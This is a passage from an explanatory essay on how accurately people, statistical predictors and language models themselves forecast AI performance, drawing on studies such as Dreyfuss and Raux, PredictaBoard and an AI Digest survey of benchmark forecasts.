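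Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that such errors come from human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. In their main experiment, 911 participants earned money for accurately predicting whether ChatGPT 3.5 would solve school maths problems, and another 222 made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. ChatGPT solved 82% of the 414 problems, against 67% for the average person, and did no better on the problems that people found easy. Participants still expected it to do better on those problems, and their forecasts for ChatGPT fell with human difficulty about half as steeply as their forecasts for a person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65).

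Practice did not fully correct this. In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans were better on the easy problems and the AI on the hard ones. At the end, 34% of those who had worked with a chatbot that had a name and a typing effect gave it every problem, including the easy ones. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a plain "black box", only 15% did.

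Projection would explain why someone might expect GPT-4 to find the obvious move in tic-tac-toe but not to program the game. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People also project when they predict a model's choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

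Other results limit the theory. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports an experiment in which 577 participants used an AI to generate diagrams. They used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Human difficulty can also predict how well a model will do. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments, and the models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own reports did. Dreyfuss and Raux used one older model and a set of problems on which human difficulty happened not to predict the model's performance, so their participants were applying a rule of thumb that works in some other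 settings.

None of these experiments fills the gap in the quiz's data, because none compares AI experts with other people at predicting single answers. The experts in *SciPredict* are experts in the science, and they rated the questions rather than the models.

A public rerun of the quiz with a newer model is also hard to find. The closest is *When 159,973 Humans*, an account by the company Recall of crowd predictions about GPT-5. Participants mostly foresaw that GPT-5 would get better at obeying an instruction to avoid em dashes, and they also did well at predicting its results on a test of ethical boundaries, but they struggled to predict its technical capabilities. This is weak evidence because Recall ran the exercise and chose the tests itself. Giving the original 28 tasks to a current model might not reveal much either, because if it solved nearly all of them, a player could do well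 by entering 0.95 every time.

### Can software predict the errors?

People may forecast badly because they have seen too few of a model's answers. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *PredictaBoard* by training statistical predictors on records of which benchmark questions a model had got right. They trained 12 simple predictors for each of 41 language models. Each predictor then estimated from the wording of a new question whether its model would answer correctly.

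Most of the predictors were close to useless. One measure was the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and only a few predictors came near 0.7. On a second measure, stating the model's overall success rate for every question scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best predictors reached about 0.15. The predictors did even worse on a benchmark they had not trained on.

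More sophisticated predictors might do better, since these used only standard classifiers and numerical summaries of each question's text. But the results suggest that the difficulty comes partly from the models and not only from human forecasters. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) similarly found that a model's performance varied widely between tasks built from the same dataset. Subject matter did not explain the variation, and it was also a poor guide to what GPT-4 could do in Carlini's quiz.

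Language models also have difficulty predicting their own performance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they went on to solve than for those they failed.

Some of this literature overstates how well people did on the quiz. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that people only marginally beat random guessing, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes the result in almost the same way. The public averages don't support this, because players' mean loss is about twice that of answering 50% to every question.

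### Forecasts of benchmark scores went better

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the 421 participants' answers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X posts, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

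The survey also asked participants for 80% intervals. If they had been perfectly calibrated on each question, every figure in the last column of the table would be 80%.

| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
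| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasts for Cybench were too low, partly because some participants thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The least accurate forecasts were for revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but the forecasts would still have been too low with the correct one, because many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew almost fivefold.

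In the pooled answers, about 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, compared with 65% for revenue and public concern. The benchmark figure is close to ideal and very different from what Carlini found. However, the forecasts were for only one year ahead, and giving an interval was optional. On a typical question, fewer than 40% of respondents gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

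Some of the accuracy was also luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. These errors offset each other in the overall median, which was nearly perfect.

The survey also asked yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of these had a clear result, and all three ratings went up. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, for an average log-loss of 0.72, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the participants by, but they had no obvious advantage on these questions, which weren't about benchmarks.

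In the forecasting tournament that separated AI experts from superforecasters, the experts were better at predicting mid-2023 scores on two benchmarks, though they were probably overconfident about extreme results. Knowing the field may help people predict trends even if it doesn't help them predict single answers.

### Why a trend can be easier than a task

A benchmark score is an average over many problems, so good and bad luck on single problems largely cancel out. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each one, its score would typically land within about two percentage points of 50%, even though nobody could predict the result on any one problem better than chance. Results on real problems are not independent, because a better model tends to do better on all of them, but a trend line tracks this shared improvement.

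Someone who knew in advance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be 80.9%, but not which problems the model would fail, could have entered 0.809 for every problem. Their average log-loss would have been 0.49, well below the 0.69 from entering 0.5 every time. Players of Carlini's quiz have no such number to start from, because they don't know how many of the 28 tasks GPT-4 solved and the tasks have no earlier scores to extrapolate.

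People still make mistakes when they forecast AI progress from trends. Participants in the AI Digest survey expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, and so did *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports the opposite mistake. Its writer had forecast in January how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, and by early March the forecast already looked clearly too low.
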